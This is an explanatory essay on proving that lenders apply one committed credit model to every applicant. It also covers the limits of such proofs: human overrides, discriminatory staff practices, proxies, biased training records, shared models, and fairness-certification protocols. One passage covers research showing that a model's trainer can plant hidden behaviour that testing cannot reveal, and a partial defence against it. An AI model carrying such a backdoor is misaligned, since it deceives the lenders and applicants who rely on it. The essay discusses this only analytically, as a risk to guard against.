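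In some systems the verifier is a notary, which signs a commitment to the session. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains one such protocol. The user can later show selected parts of the signed record to someone who took no part in the session (*VET Your Agent*, 2025). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares joint computation with two other designs, one in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic and one in which trusted hardware fetches the page. The industry calls all three "zkTLS", and *πCreds* (2026) lists several implementations in production.

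The verifier has to be independent of both the lender and the applicant. If the manager acts as verifier for Ben, the two of them together hold the whole key and can forge any salary page. An auditor could be the verifier instead.

DECO's security argument assumes an honest server. If an employer's website shows the wrong salary, the applicant can prove only that the website showed that figure.

### The choice of data and unequal help

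A lender with accurate data can still influence a result by choosing which data to collect. It could request extra records only from applicants it favours, and keep only the records that help them. It could instead commit to a general rule for when to use each kind of data. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, has a rule of this kind. The automated underwriting program it provides to lenders assesses cash flow only when no borrower on the application has a credit score (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*). The circuit should check that each application includes every source the lender's rule requires, or explicitly marks it as missing.

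Staff can also help some applicants more than others. Suppose an employee tells Ben that regular overtime counts as income. His income band rises from 4 to 5, and his score from 9 to 13. Another applicant with the same overtime isn't told this, and the lender refuses her. Both applicants told the truth, and both proofs verify.

Bhutta and colleagues found signs of unequal service in a survey of recent mortgage borrowers. Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays. The survey covers only people who got a loan, so it can't show how often poor service ended in a refusal. The same survey gave no evidence that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes.

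### Overrides, price exceptions and steering

Many lenders let employees decide some applications by hand. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank, from at least 2015 to 2021, employees who manually reviewed applications for store-branded and similar credit cards looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan as a sign of Armenian origin, especially in applications from around Glendale, California. They examined these applications more closely and often refused them. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

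Citibank agreed to the order without admitting the findings. The bank has since paid a $24.5 million penalty and compensation, according to the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025).

A proof covering only the model would not have exposed this. When the model sends an application for manual review, its correct output is "refer to a person", and the lender can prove that the model produced it whatever the person then does.

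Staff may also have discretion over prices. In 2021, CFPB examiners reported that mortgage lenders had discriminated against African American and female borrowers when granting price exceptions. The lenders made these exceptions to match competitors' offers but had not kept documents to support them (ABA Banking Journal, 2021).

A loan officer can also steer an applicant towards a more expensive product. The applicant then applies for that product, and the lender can truthfully prove that it used the right model. To find illegal steering in mortgage lending, CFPB examiners have to examine how staff dealt with people before the model ran.

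### What automated recommendations explain in mortgage refusals

In a 2025 *Journal of Finance* study, Bhutta and colleagues measured how much of the racial gap in mortgage refusals arises before an automated recommendation and how much after. They used the confidential version of the federal mortgage filings, which includes credit scores. Their main sample has nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans, excluding withdrawn or incomplete applications.

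Each application had gone through one of three underwriting programs run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac (a similar company) or the Federal Housing Administration. These programs can't use race or a stand-in for it, such as neighbourhood. Their recommendations don't bind the lender, whose own underwriters make the final decision.

Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues first compared refusal rates without adjustment, then among applicants with the same recommendation. They then also adjusted for credit score, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, income, location, lender and a few other factors.

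| Gap in refusals compared with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Same recommendation and similar observed risk | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Lenders refused about 7% of the applicants the programs recommended and approved about 40% of those the programs did not recommend. Overall, the lender's decision differed from the recommendation for 9% of applications, and for 15% of those from Black applicants. Some of these differences come from lenders' own stricter rules, which they may apply to everyone.

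Bhutta and colleagues argue that the final 2 points overstate discrimination against Black applicants, because lenders also consider risks missing from the data, such as low cash reserves. Even among applicants with similar observed risk, the race-blind programs were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white ones. The unexplained gap was also 3.8 points at the third of lenders that were strictest with white applicants, compared with 0.7 at the most lenient third. In a smaller sample, stricter lenders' loans had fewer late payments, which suggests that their standards screen out some risk.

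This is good evidence that hidden risk explains part of the gap, but it doesn't show how much. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the programs' own unexplained gaps were close to zero, so hidden factors that the programs use can't account for much of the difference. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Even if those reasons are genuine, they may reflect less help from staff.

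*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) covers nearly all US mortgage applications and finds that the gaps shrink after similar adjustments but remain economically meaningful.

Evidence also conflicts on whether automation removes the gap. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises research in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not adjust rejection rates for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained Black–white gap was about 2 percentage points larger at online-focused "fintech" lenders than elsewhere.

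The table gives a rough idea of what different proofs could achieve. Comparing applicants with the same recommendation removes 4.8 points of the 9.1-point gap between Black and white applicants. A proof covering only the underwriting program would verify the step behind those 4.8 points but would not reduce them. The program was already race-blind, and one rule produces different approval rates for groups whose recorded data differ. Some groups' credit files are also less informative. The other 4.3 points (47%) arise outside what the proof covers.

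On these estimates, at most about 2 points of the 9.1-point gap, or 22%, could come from lenders treating similar Black and white applicants differently. The 22% assumes that the recorded risk data are themselves free of unequal treatment. It may also be too low for other kinds of credit, because regulators watch mortgage lending unusually closely. To prevent all such unequal treatment, a proof would have to cover the human decisions too. Lenders could include their own fixed rules in the commitment, but that would only verify those rules.

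### People who never apply

Uniformity covers only people who apply, so a lender can satisfy it while discouraging others from applying. The lender might show its advertisements mainly to one group, or a loan officer might leave some enquiries unanswered. Franzese and colleagues cite reports of racial and gender bias in how Facebook targets and delivers advertisements.

Bhutta and colleagues looked for discouragement at a slightly later stage. When a mortgage lender checks someone's credit, the bureau records an inquiry, so the researchers compared the number of people with inquiries in mid-2020 with the number of formal applications. At lower credit scores, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to apply after an inquiry. Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to apply at all scores. The researchers found no consistent evidence of bias, but the inquiry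 data covered only people who already had a mortgage and so missed first-time buyers.

A lender could start its public log at the credit check instead of the application, and an auditor could compare the log with the credit bureau's record of inquiries. This would reveal people who dropped out after the check, though not why they did. The log would still omit anyone whose email the lender ignored. Researchers can test for that by sending lenders matched emails from people who appear to differ only in race.

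### Widening what the proof covers

A lender can extend its commitment in both directions. To cover data preparation, the circuit starts from the signed file instead of finished features. Take the credit card applicant with monthly debt payments of $1,500 and an income of $5,000. Her debt-to-income ratio, multiplied by 100, is 30. Circuits have no ordinary division, so the lender supplies the answer and a remainder, and the circuit checks that

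100 × 1,500 = (30 × 5,000) + 0

and that the remainder, here 0, is at least 0 and less than 5,000. For features that depend on time, the circuit can take the date from the application's log entry. A lender whose server used the wrong date, as Equifax's did, would then be unable to prove any result that the mistake had changed.

Overrides need a second function, F, which combines the model's result with a human input h:

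final result = F(x, M(x), h)

If nobody intervenes, h is empty and F returns the model's result. Otherwise h contains a reason code, a hash of the supporting document, and the signatures of two employees. The lender commits to F along with the model. In the example, F might allow staff to approve only applicants who score 8 or 9, and only for reasons on a fixed list. The manager could still approve Ben, who scored 9, but he would have to log the override, attach a document and persuade a colleague to sign. If he approved someone who scored 6, the lender could not produce a valid proof.

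The log can show publicly that an override took place and keep the reason in a commitment for the auditor. It has to include overrides that refuse applicants as well as those that approve them, because in the mortgage data, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants despite a favourable recommendation and more likely to approve white applicants despite an unfavourable one.

The same method works for other kinds of discretion:

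- For a price exception, F can require a hash of the competing offer, and the applicant can prove where the offer came from with a web-session proof.
- When staff help someone correct an application, the log can record each change and who suggested it. The auditor can then compare how much help different groups received.
- To limit steering, the lender can run the decision function of every similar product on the same data and list in the applicant's notice all those she qualifies for.

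A logged reason can still be false. According to the CFPB, a Citibank employee in 2016 wanted to refuse an applicant whose surname ended in -yan and asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and a second later the employee replied that the application was "declined due to possible credit abuse". If staff had to log such a reason, nobody could change it later, but the circuit couldn't check whether it was the real one.

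An auditor therefore has to review a sample of overrides and compare how often staff use each reason for different groups. At Citibank, a regression on the manually reviewed applications showed a statistically significant disparity, but an occasional favour or grudge would be much harder to detect that way.

### Judgements that a circuit cannot check

An underwriter may disregard a missed payment if the applicant has a good explanation. If Ana and Ben both blame a hospital stay, the underwriter has to decide whether to believe them. The circuit can check that an authorised person made this decision, when they made it, and that the result stayed within the committed limits, but not whether the underwriter was right or would have believed the same story from someone else. The same is true when an underwriter judges whether an unsigned document looks genuine or a property valuation is reasonable.

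The lender could replace the judgement with a rule, such as ignoring one missed payment if a hospital has signed a record of the stay. The circuit can check that, but an applicant with an equally good reason that the rule doesn't cover gets no relief. The lender could instead use a committed language model to assess the explanations. Existing systems can prove that such a model produced a given output, but the proof would show only that the lender applied the same model to both letters, not that the model assessed either one well.

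A lender that wants to keep human judgement can limit how often staff override the model. Suppose its published rules allow overrides for at most 2% of applications. Anyone can count the overrides in the log, and every other applicant gets the result that the committed function gives on their recorded data.

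## Why one model for everyone can still be unfair

Suppose a lender has closed all these gaps. Its log is complete, its data are correct, and its staff never override a result. The decision function it committed to reads:

"Approve applicants from group A who score at least 620 and applicants from group B who score at least 660."

Two applicants, one from each group, both score 640. The lender approves the first and refuses the second. Both proofs verify, because the lender applied one function to everyone.

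### Any set of models is a single function

A lender can build such a function from any models it likes. Take two models, M₁ and M₂, and a selector S, which is a rule that looks at an applicant's data and picks one of the models. Then define

F(x) = M₁(x) if S(x) = 1, and M₂(x) if S(x) = 2.

A function F that selects a model for each applicant and then applies it is still a single function, so the lender can commit to it. Using a harsher model for some applicants counts as model switching only if the lender commits to the models but not to the rule that selects between them.

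The separate group cutoffs in OATH, the sampling protocol described earlier, work as a selector of this kind. The circuit in effect computes

result = a × [score ≥ cutoff for A] + b × [score ≥ cutoff for B]

Here a is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, b is defined the same way for group B, and each bracket is 1 if its comparison holds and 0 otherwise. Franzese and colleagues use the cutoffs to make a model fairer, but the same formula works equally well with cutoffs that make it less fair.

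In the extreme case, the function could be a list of names with a decision beside each. Uniformity only prevents the lender from giving different results to applicants whose recorded data are identical. If the data include an application number, no two applicants have identical data, so every pattern of results fits some single function.

In 1982 the law professor Westen argued that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until some outside value determines which people are alike. In a committed model, the choice of inputs partly determines which applicants count as alike.

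### Public inputs and a model fixed in advance

The claim that a lender used the same model for everyone is more informative if the public knows which inputs the model may use. Because the circuit is public, a lender can show, for instance, that the model has no input for race. Kroll and colleagues give blindness to race in credit underwriting as an example of a policy that technical tools can verify.

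A short list of inputs also makes it hard to single anyone out. Suppose the circuit accepts only an income band from 1 to 10, a debt band from 1 to 10, and one of 20 values for years employed. That allows 2,000 possible records, so 100,000 applicants would average 50 per record. The manager could write a rule that approves Ben's record, but it would also approve everyone else with the same record.

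This protection weakens as the list of variables grows. Kroll and colleagues warn that a tax agency could single people out by giving extra weight to one combination of postcode, gender and birth month. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, about 400 people would fit each combination. If one resident in 50 applies for a loan each year, a lender's rule for one combination would affect about eight applicants a year. With a thousand variables, almost every applicant has a unique record.

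Procedural regularity also requires the lender to commit to the model before it knows who will apply. This stops it from shaping the model around a stranger, but a manager may know months ahead that a particular person plans to apply. Every lender also knows that both men and women will apply, so committing early doesn't stop it from writing a rule that burdens one sex.

Secret weights also leave a risk of hidden behaviour. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A lender could buy such a model and commit to it in good faith, and every proof would still verify. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues offered a partial defence, showing that a user can remove the effects of hidden behaviour without finding it when the true pattern in the data is simple enough, for example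 close to a linear formula. Restricting the model to a short list of coarse inputs is another defence, because an auditor can then try all 2,000 possible records and see every decision the model could make.

### Uniform with a gap, and equal without uniformity

Suppose a lender applies one committed rule to 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B. The lender has satisfied uniformity, but its demographic parity gap is 18 percentage points.

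A second lender also has 1,000 applicants from each group, but it secretly alternates between two models. Each model decides 500 applications from each group and approves 250 of those 500. The lender therefore approves half of each group, and the gap in approval rates is zero. But if the two models' decisions are unrelated, the models give different answers for about 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants. Those people would have received the opposite decision if their application had arrived one place earlier in the queue.

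An auditor who measured only the gap would pass the second lender and question the first, and an auditor who checked only proofs against a commitment would reach the opposite conclusions.

The 18-point gap doesn't by itself show that the first lender's rule is unfair. One group might be more likely to repay than the other, though that difference could reflect past discrimination. The gap might also come from the model's inputs, the records the lender trained it on, or missing information in applicants' credit files.

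### Stand-ins for protected traits

A model can treat groups differently without having the group as an input. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least 620 points, but deducts 40 points from applicants in certain postcodes, so that they need 660 before the deduction. If 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in those postcodes, the lender has nearly recreated the rule with separate cutoffs, and it can still truthfully prove that its circuit doesn't take the group as an input.

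*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls such stand-ins redundant encodings of group membership. The paper discusses a *Wall Street Journal* report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories by their browsing history, location and shopping. Capital One used the categories to decide which credit card to show each visitor. A system like that can separate people partly by race even if race is not one of its inputs.

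It is less clear how much ordinary credit data act as stand-ins for traits such as race. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) cite earlier research finding that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as stand-ins for race or ethnicity. In their own tests, however, machine-learning models were better than a simpler statistical model at inferring from credit reports who belonged to a minority or had a low income. A lender that moves from a simple score to a flexible model with hundreds of inputs therefore has more reason to check for stand-ins.

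### Training on biased outcomes

A model learns from what someone recorded about past borrowers, which may differ from what happened. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, pay late, but staff waive half of group A's late payments without recording them and record all of group B's. The records then show late payment rates of 5% for group A and 10% for group B. A model trained on these records will treat features common in group B as signs of risk. It will also look accurate to anyone who tests it on the same records.

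Other outcomes are missing altogether, because a lender sees how people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to refuse most applicants from one neighbourhood, the model has few examples from which to learn that many of them would have repaid.

A refusal also affects what other lenders see later, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a repayment record. The thin record makes the next refusal more likely, a persistence that Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". A uniform model trained on such records carries earlier unequal treatment forward, even if nobody at the lender now treats anyone differently.

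### Less informative credit files

A score can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson measured this for a widely used US credit score, VantageScore 3.0. They linked credit bureau records for 50 million anonymised consumers to property records and to marketing data, from which they inferred race and ethnicity.

Blattner and Nelson wanted to know how well the score predicted default for all mortgage applicants, including those lenders had refused. Refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

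The main measure was the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. This measure is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The difference in accuracy might have come from the model. US law doesn't let a credit score use race, and minorities make up a small part of the training data, so a single formula might fit them badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants with up to 219 credit-report variables. They then trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving the groups equal weight in training. Neither change narrowed the difference much. A lender that committed to a separate model for each group would therefore gain very little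 accuracy for the people it scores least accurately.

Differences in the credit files themselves accounted for more of the accuracy gap, roughly half. For people with one or two accounts on file, the accuracy measure was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Files with a serious past default were also less informative about the future, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding payday-loan records did not reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson found some evidence that minority applicants' first defaults are harder to predict, possibly because their incomes are less stable.

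An uninformative file can hurt a reliable borrower even if the model is not biased against her. A lender that can't learn much from a file has to lean on the average applicant. Suppose the average risk of default is 10% and the cutoff is 8%. Two applicants have files that each suggest a risk of 4%. The first file is detailed, so the lender gives it a weight of 80% and the average a weight of 20%:

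(0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 5.2%

The second file is thin and gets a weight of only 30%:

(0.3 × 4%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 8.2%

The same formula approves the first applicant and refuses the second. If the average applicant's risk were below the cutoff, a thin credit file would instead help some people who were likely to default.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would shrink the disparities in mortgage approval rates by up to half. That figure comes from a simulated market with simplifying assumptions, such as that errors in the scores follow a bell curve, so it is less certain than the measured differences in accuracy. Both results suggest that the remedy is better data, such as verified records of rent or income, which a proof about the model can't add to an applicant's file.

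### Similar people and similar results

Uniformity only requires treating applicants with identical data the same way. Dwork and colleagues propose a broader standard, now usually called individual fairness, under which similar people get similar results.

Their definition starts with a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 for people who are completely different. The decision rule may use chance, so it gives each applicant a probability of approval. In the simplest case, with only approval and refusal as results, the rule is individually fair if

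|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of applicants.

An ordinary cutoff fails this test. Suppose scores run from 0 to 20 and each point of difference adds 0.05 to the distance. With a cutoff of 10, Ben is refused with a score of 9, while an applicant with 10 is approved. Their approval probabilities differ by 1, but the distance between the two applicants is only 0.05. An individually fair rule would have to raise the probability gradually with the score, for example from 45% at 9 to 50% at 10. Many lenders would dislike deciding so many applications by lottery, and the applicants who lost would probably dislike it too.

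A procedure can also be individually fair without applying the same model to everyone. Suppose the lender that secretly alternates two models chooses between them with a fair coin, and each model satisfies the definition. An applicant's chance of approval is then the average of her chances under the two models. These averages differ between any two applicants by no more than d allows, so the combined procedure also satisfies the definition, even though the lender has broken its commitment to use one model.

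Equal approval rates don't guarantee individual fairness either. A lender could approve 500 people from each group, choosing the most reliable applicants from group A and the least reliable from group B. Dwork and colleagues warn that someone might do this deliberately, so that the resulting defaults would seem to justify refusing group B in future. A lender could do this using a committed model, with equal approval rates and a valid proof for every decision.

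Individual fairness permits unequal approval rates when the groups' scores differ. If group B's scores have the same distribution as group A's, shifted down by 3.6 points, the distance between the groups is 3.6 × 0.05 = 0.18, so an individually fair rule could produce a gap in approval rates of up to 18 percentage points.

Much depends on who chooses the distance. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to dispute, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They admit that justifying a particular distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. The distance has to supply an outside judgement about who is alike, which Westen found missing from the bare principle.

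*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) handles uniformity and fairness separately. It uses a commitment to ensure uniformity, and a separate certificate shows each customer how far her other data could change without changing her result, whatever her race or sex. The distance measure ignores race and sex but counts every other input equally. Two applicants with the same finances and different postcodes are therefore some distance apart, and a model could treat them differently without much reducing the distance certified for either. A measure that gave postcodes no weight would expose the 40-point deduction.

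### The same mistake at every lender

Consistency can make a mistake more harmful when several lenders use the same model, because they all repeat it. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one creditworthy person in 100,000. If they share a model, they will all refuse the same 10,000, even though each lender makes no more mistakes than before. Every common measure of group fairness could still look good, because those measures compare averages across groups and don't show whether the same individuals are refused each time.

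In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenisation and test whether it grows when decision-makers share parts of their systems. On standard datasets for fairness research, sharing training data reliably made it worse, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

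*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) includes lending among the fields where shared systems are increasingly common, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own. Sharing means that one error can affect many lenders at once, as in 2022, when a coding error on an Equifax server supplied them with wrong scores. Cryptographic proofs could make sharing more common, because a small lender might buy a ready-made model and circuit from the same supplier as its competitors instead of paying for its own.

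Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, credit the exclusion objection mainly to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, and reject it. Their main example is hiring. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. Using different rankings also doesn't protect people who are nearly good enough. Someone every firm ranks second can miss every job if each firm ranks a different person first. Hedden and Raghavan say the argument extends to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

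That describes mortgages better than credit cards. A card issuer usually approves everyone whose estimated risk is below its cutoff, and has no fixed number of cards to give out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed cutoffs, an applicant is more likely to get at least one approval when firms use different algorithms, but they reply that this assumes more jobs are available. That reply is weaker for lending, where more approvals can simply mean more loans.

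They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to changes in people's records. But a thin credit file grows only if someone lends to its owner, so a refused borrower may have little chance to change their record.

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. If the first few borrowers of an unfamiliar type happen to default, lenders that share a model may all stop lending to that type and never find out that most of them would have repaid. Separate lenders, each learning from its own borrowers, are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for decision-makers who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that currently looks best. Over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often than one group that shares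 all its information. A lender can reduce the problem by randomly approving some applicants who narrowly miss its cutoff, as in the experiments described earlier.

Shared models may reduce accuracy too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one firm using it alone. Separate algorithms provide more independent information. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did better still, though they doubt building one would always be practical.

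### Finding and correcting a consistent error

Within one lender, the case for consistency is stronger, because the alternative is usually a manager who approves his friends rather than a healthy variety of models. If every result comes from the committed function, he can't secretly make an exception for a friend, and an employee can't quietly refuse applicants because of their surnames.

Discrimination may also be easier to detect and eliminate when results come directly from one algorithm, as Hedden and Raghavan note. Suppose a lender's model treats any six-month break in employment as a warning sign, and so refuses 3,000 reliable applicants a year who took parental leave. An auditor who tests that feature will see the effect at once. If 60 loan officers instead had 60 different prejudices, each affecting 50 applicants, investigators would have to find each prejudice separately, often with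 too few cases to distinguish it from chance.

Once someone finds the error, the lender can correct the model, rerun it on saved applications, and write to everyone whose result changes. Equifax counted the people it had scored at least 10 points too low, which nobody could do for applicants a loan officer rejected on a hunch.

Still, a lender may never notice the error unless it looks for it, because the reliable applicants it wrongly refuses leave no repayment record with it. It can learn about them from its experimental approvals, or by following how refused applicants repay other loans, as Blattner and Nelson did.

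Lenders can also keep the benefits of consistency without sharing a model, since each can commit to its own. The public can't tell from the commitments whether lenders share a model. Each lender mixes its own random string into the hash, so two lenders that bought the same model would publish different commitments. A regulator concerned about shared errors would have to ask each lender where its model and training data came from.

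## Adding a proof that the committed model is fair

A lender can prove facts about its committed model as a whole, as well as about individual results. To certify its approval rates, it would prove this statement:

"I know M and r such that com = Commit(M; r), and M's approval rates for the two groups differ by at most c on the data set D."

Here com must be the same string as in the applicants' proofs, so that the certified model is the one that decided their applications. As before, M includes the cutoffs and fixed rules.

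Existing systems differ in what they certify. Confidential-PROFITT (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) certifies how a lender trained its model. FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) certifies how the model behaves around one applicant. FairZK certifies a limit calculated from the model's weights, and ZK-SR117 (Uddin and colleagues) certifies a gap measured on a sample of applications.

| System | What the proof certifies | Data it relies on | Proving time |
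|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | A decision tree meets fairness limits on its training records | The lender's own training records | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | Nobody similar to this applicant would get a different result | One applicant's data | 1.17 minutes per applicant on German credit data |
| FairZK | An upper bound on the difference between two groups | The groups' averages and ranges | 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression |
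| ZK-SR117 | The approval gap on a sample | 32,768 mortgage applications | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 proofs |

### Fair training

*Confidential-PROFITT* identifies two problems with auditing a finished model. The result can depend heavily on which test records the auditor chose, and the lender may have to share its model or data. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore designed a way to train decision trees that limits unfairness as the trees are grown, with adjustable strictness.

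The lender commits to the finished tree and the training records. It then proves in zero knowledge that the paths those records take through the tree satisfy the fairness limits. For example, if 620 of 1,000 men and 590 of 1,000 women reach leaves marked "approve", the demographic parity gap is 3 percentage points. The proof also checks the branches inside the tree.

The method works for the demographic parity gap and for equalised odds, which means equal error rates in both groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it on four standard datasets, including one of credit card defaults, and extended it to sets of trees, which are closer to what lenders use. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* presents a proof for trees that anyone, including a consumer group, can check without exchanging messages with the lender.

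Certifying training has a weakness, which is that the lender supplies the records. Luck and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes the lender commits to its true training data. A dishonest lender could commit to records that look nothing like those of its applicants, and the proof would still verify. If a credit bureau had signed each record, the lender could not invent borrowers, but it could still choose which real ones to leave out.

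### A certificate for one applicant

FairProof gives each applicant a number, the radius ε. Let x* be her data, and let d measure the distance between two applicants while ignoring protected characteristics such as sex. The model is fair at x* with radius ε if, for every possible applicant x,

d(x, x*) ≤ ε implies M(x) = M(x*).

Everyone within that distance of her, of either sex, then gets the same result as she does.

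The earlier scoring example gives a simple case. The score is 4 × income band − 3 × debt band + 2 × years employed, and the cutoff is 10. Ana scores 13, so she is 3 points above the cutoff, and the nearest data that would change her result lie at a distance of

3 / √(4² + 3² + 2²) = 3 / 5.39 ≈ 0.56

Suppose the lender secretly deducts 2 points from every woman's score. Ana would score 11 as a woman and 13 as a man, which gives distances of 0.19 and 0.56. Her radius is the smaller one, 0.19. If the deduction were 4 points, the lender would give her a card as a man and refuse her one as a woman, so no radius would satisfy the definition.

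But a small radius doesn't prove bias. Ben scores 9 under the original rule, which ignores sex, and his radius is also 0.19 (1 / 5.39). One certificate can't show whether the model is biased or the applicant is just close to the cutoff.

The calculation is harder for a neural network. FairProof handles networks that divide the space of possible applicants into many flat-sided regions and apply a different linear formula in each. The lender's program starts in the applicant's region and checks the sides in order of distance from the applicant, crossing into neighbouring regions as it goes. It stops at the first side where the result changes. The program repeats this for every combination of protected characteristics and keeps the smallest distance.

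To save proving time, the program measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each side, not to the side itself. The plane is never farther away than the side, so the certified radius may be too small but never too large. The proof also reveals how many sides the search examined, which leaks a little information about the model.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on very small networks, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each. The German credit data contain 1,000 loan applications, and the protected characteristic was whether the applicant was a foreign worker. A certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. At that speed, a million certificates would take about 812 days on one machine. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and they acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

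Yadav and colleagues found that models trained with a stronger penalty against overfitting had larger radii. Earlier research had linked such penalties to fairer models, so they take this as a sign that the certificate can be used to tell fair models from unfair ones. The evidence is weak because the penalty tends to smooth a model's behaviour for everyone, whatever their sex or nationality.

The FairProof prototype does not implement a commitment to the model, which Yadav and colleagues considered outside the scope of their work. Their timings therefore leave out the commitment check.

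### A bound calculated from the weights

FairZK avoids running the model on anyone's data. For logistic regression, its proof covers the right-hand side of this inequality:

difference ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on feature i, δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature, and Δᵢ is the farthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. The first term reflects how far apart the groups' average scores are. It contains ¼ because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds ¼. The second term accounts for individuals' scatter around their group's average.

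The averages and ranges could come from public statistics, or from a private dataset whose owner proves it calculated them correctly. The bound then holds for every population that fits those figures, so the lender has no list of test cases to prepare for.

The fairness proof is fast because the work depends on the size of the model and not on the number of applicants. On a laptop, a proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds, and proofs for logistic models took milliseconds to generate and verify.

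The drawback is that the bounds are too loose to limit anything. Take the credit card model from the beginning, with weights of 3 for the debt ratio, 2 for utilisation and 0.6 for missed payments. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.2, and individuals lie up to 0.5, 0.6 and 4 from those averages. The bound is

(¼ × 0.47) + (½ × 5.1) ≈ 2.67

Every bound that *FairZK* reports is above 1, ranging from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic models and reaching 2,022 for neural networks. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so these bounds would be true of any model. *FairZK* acknowledges the problem and suggests using the number as a relative score to compare models of the same design on the same kind of data.

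The score can be uninformative even when it is only used to compare models. Two of the neural networks tested on census income data had parity gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points, but their scores were 57.0 and 54.8.

The inequality also concerns average estimated probabilities, which can be close even when approval rates differ widely. If everyone in group A had an estimated risk of 7.9% and everyone in group B had 8.1%, the averages would differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but a lender with a cutoff of 8% would approve all of group A and none of group B.

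### A gap measured on mortgage applications

ZK-SR117 runs the model on real records and proves the approval gap directly. Uddin and colleagues used 2022 federal mortgage data, restricted to ordinary home-purchase loans for main residences, which left 409,905 applications. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether the lender approved each application from income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value. They set aside 102,477 applications for testing.

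They drew a sample of 32,768 from these held-out records, with 6,166 nonwhite and 26,602 white applicants, the same proportions as in the held-out data. A circuit that added up all the results at once ran out of numerical range as the sample grew, and with 8,192 records its average error was 98%. Adding the results in pairs was exact, but the software didn't finish preparing the circuit at the sizes they needed, so they split the sample into 32 batches of 1,024. Each batch's proof publishes counts for the two groups, and anyone can add them up and calculate the gap.

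All 32 proofs verified in under two seconds in total. The proven gap was 6.24 percentage points, and the true gap across all the held-out records was 6.53. The 0.29-point difference is well within what chance would produce in a sample of this size. The same design works for other measures built from counts and sums. Uddin and colleagues also used it to prove how well the model's predicted probabilities matched outcomes.

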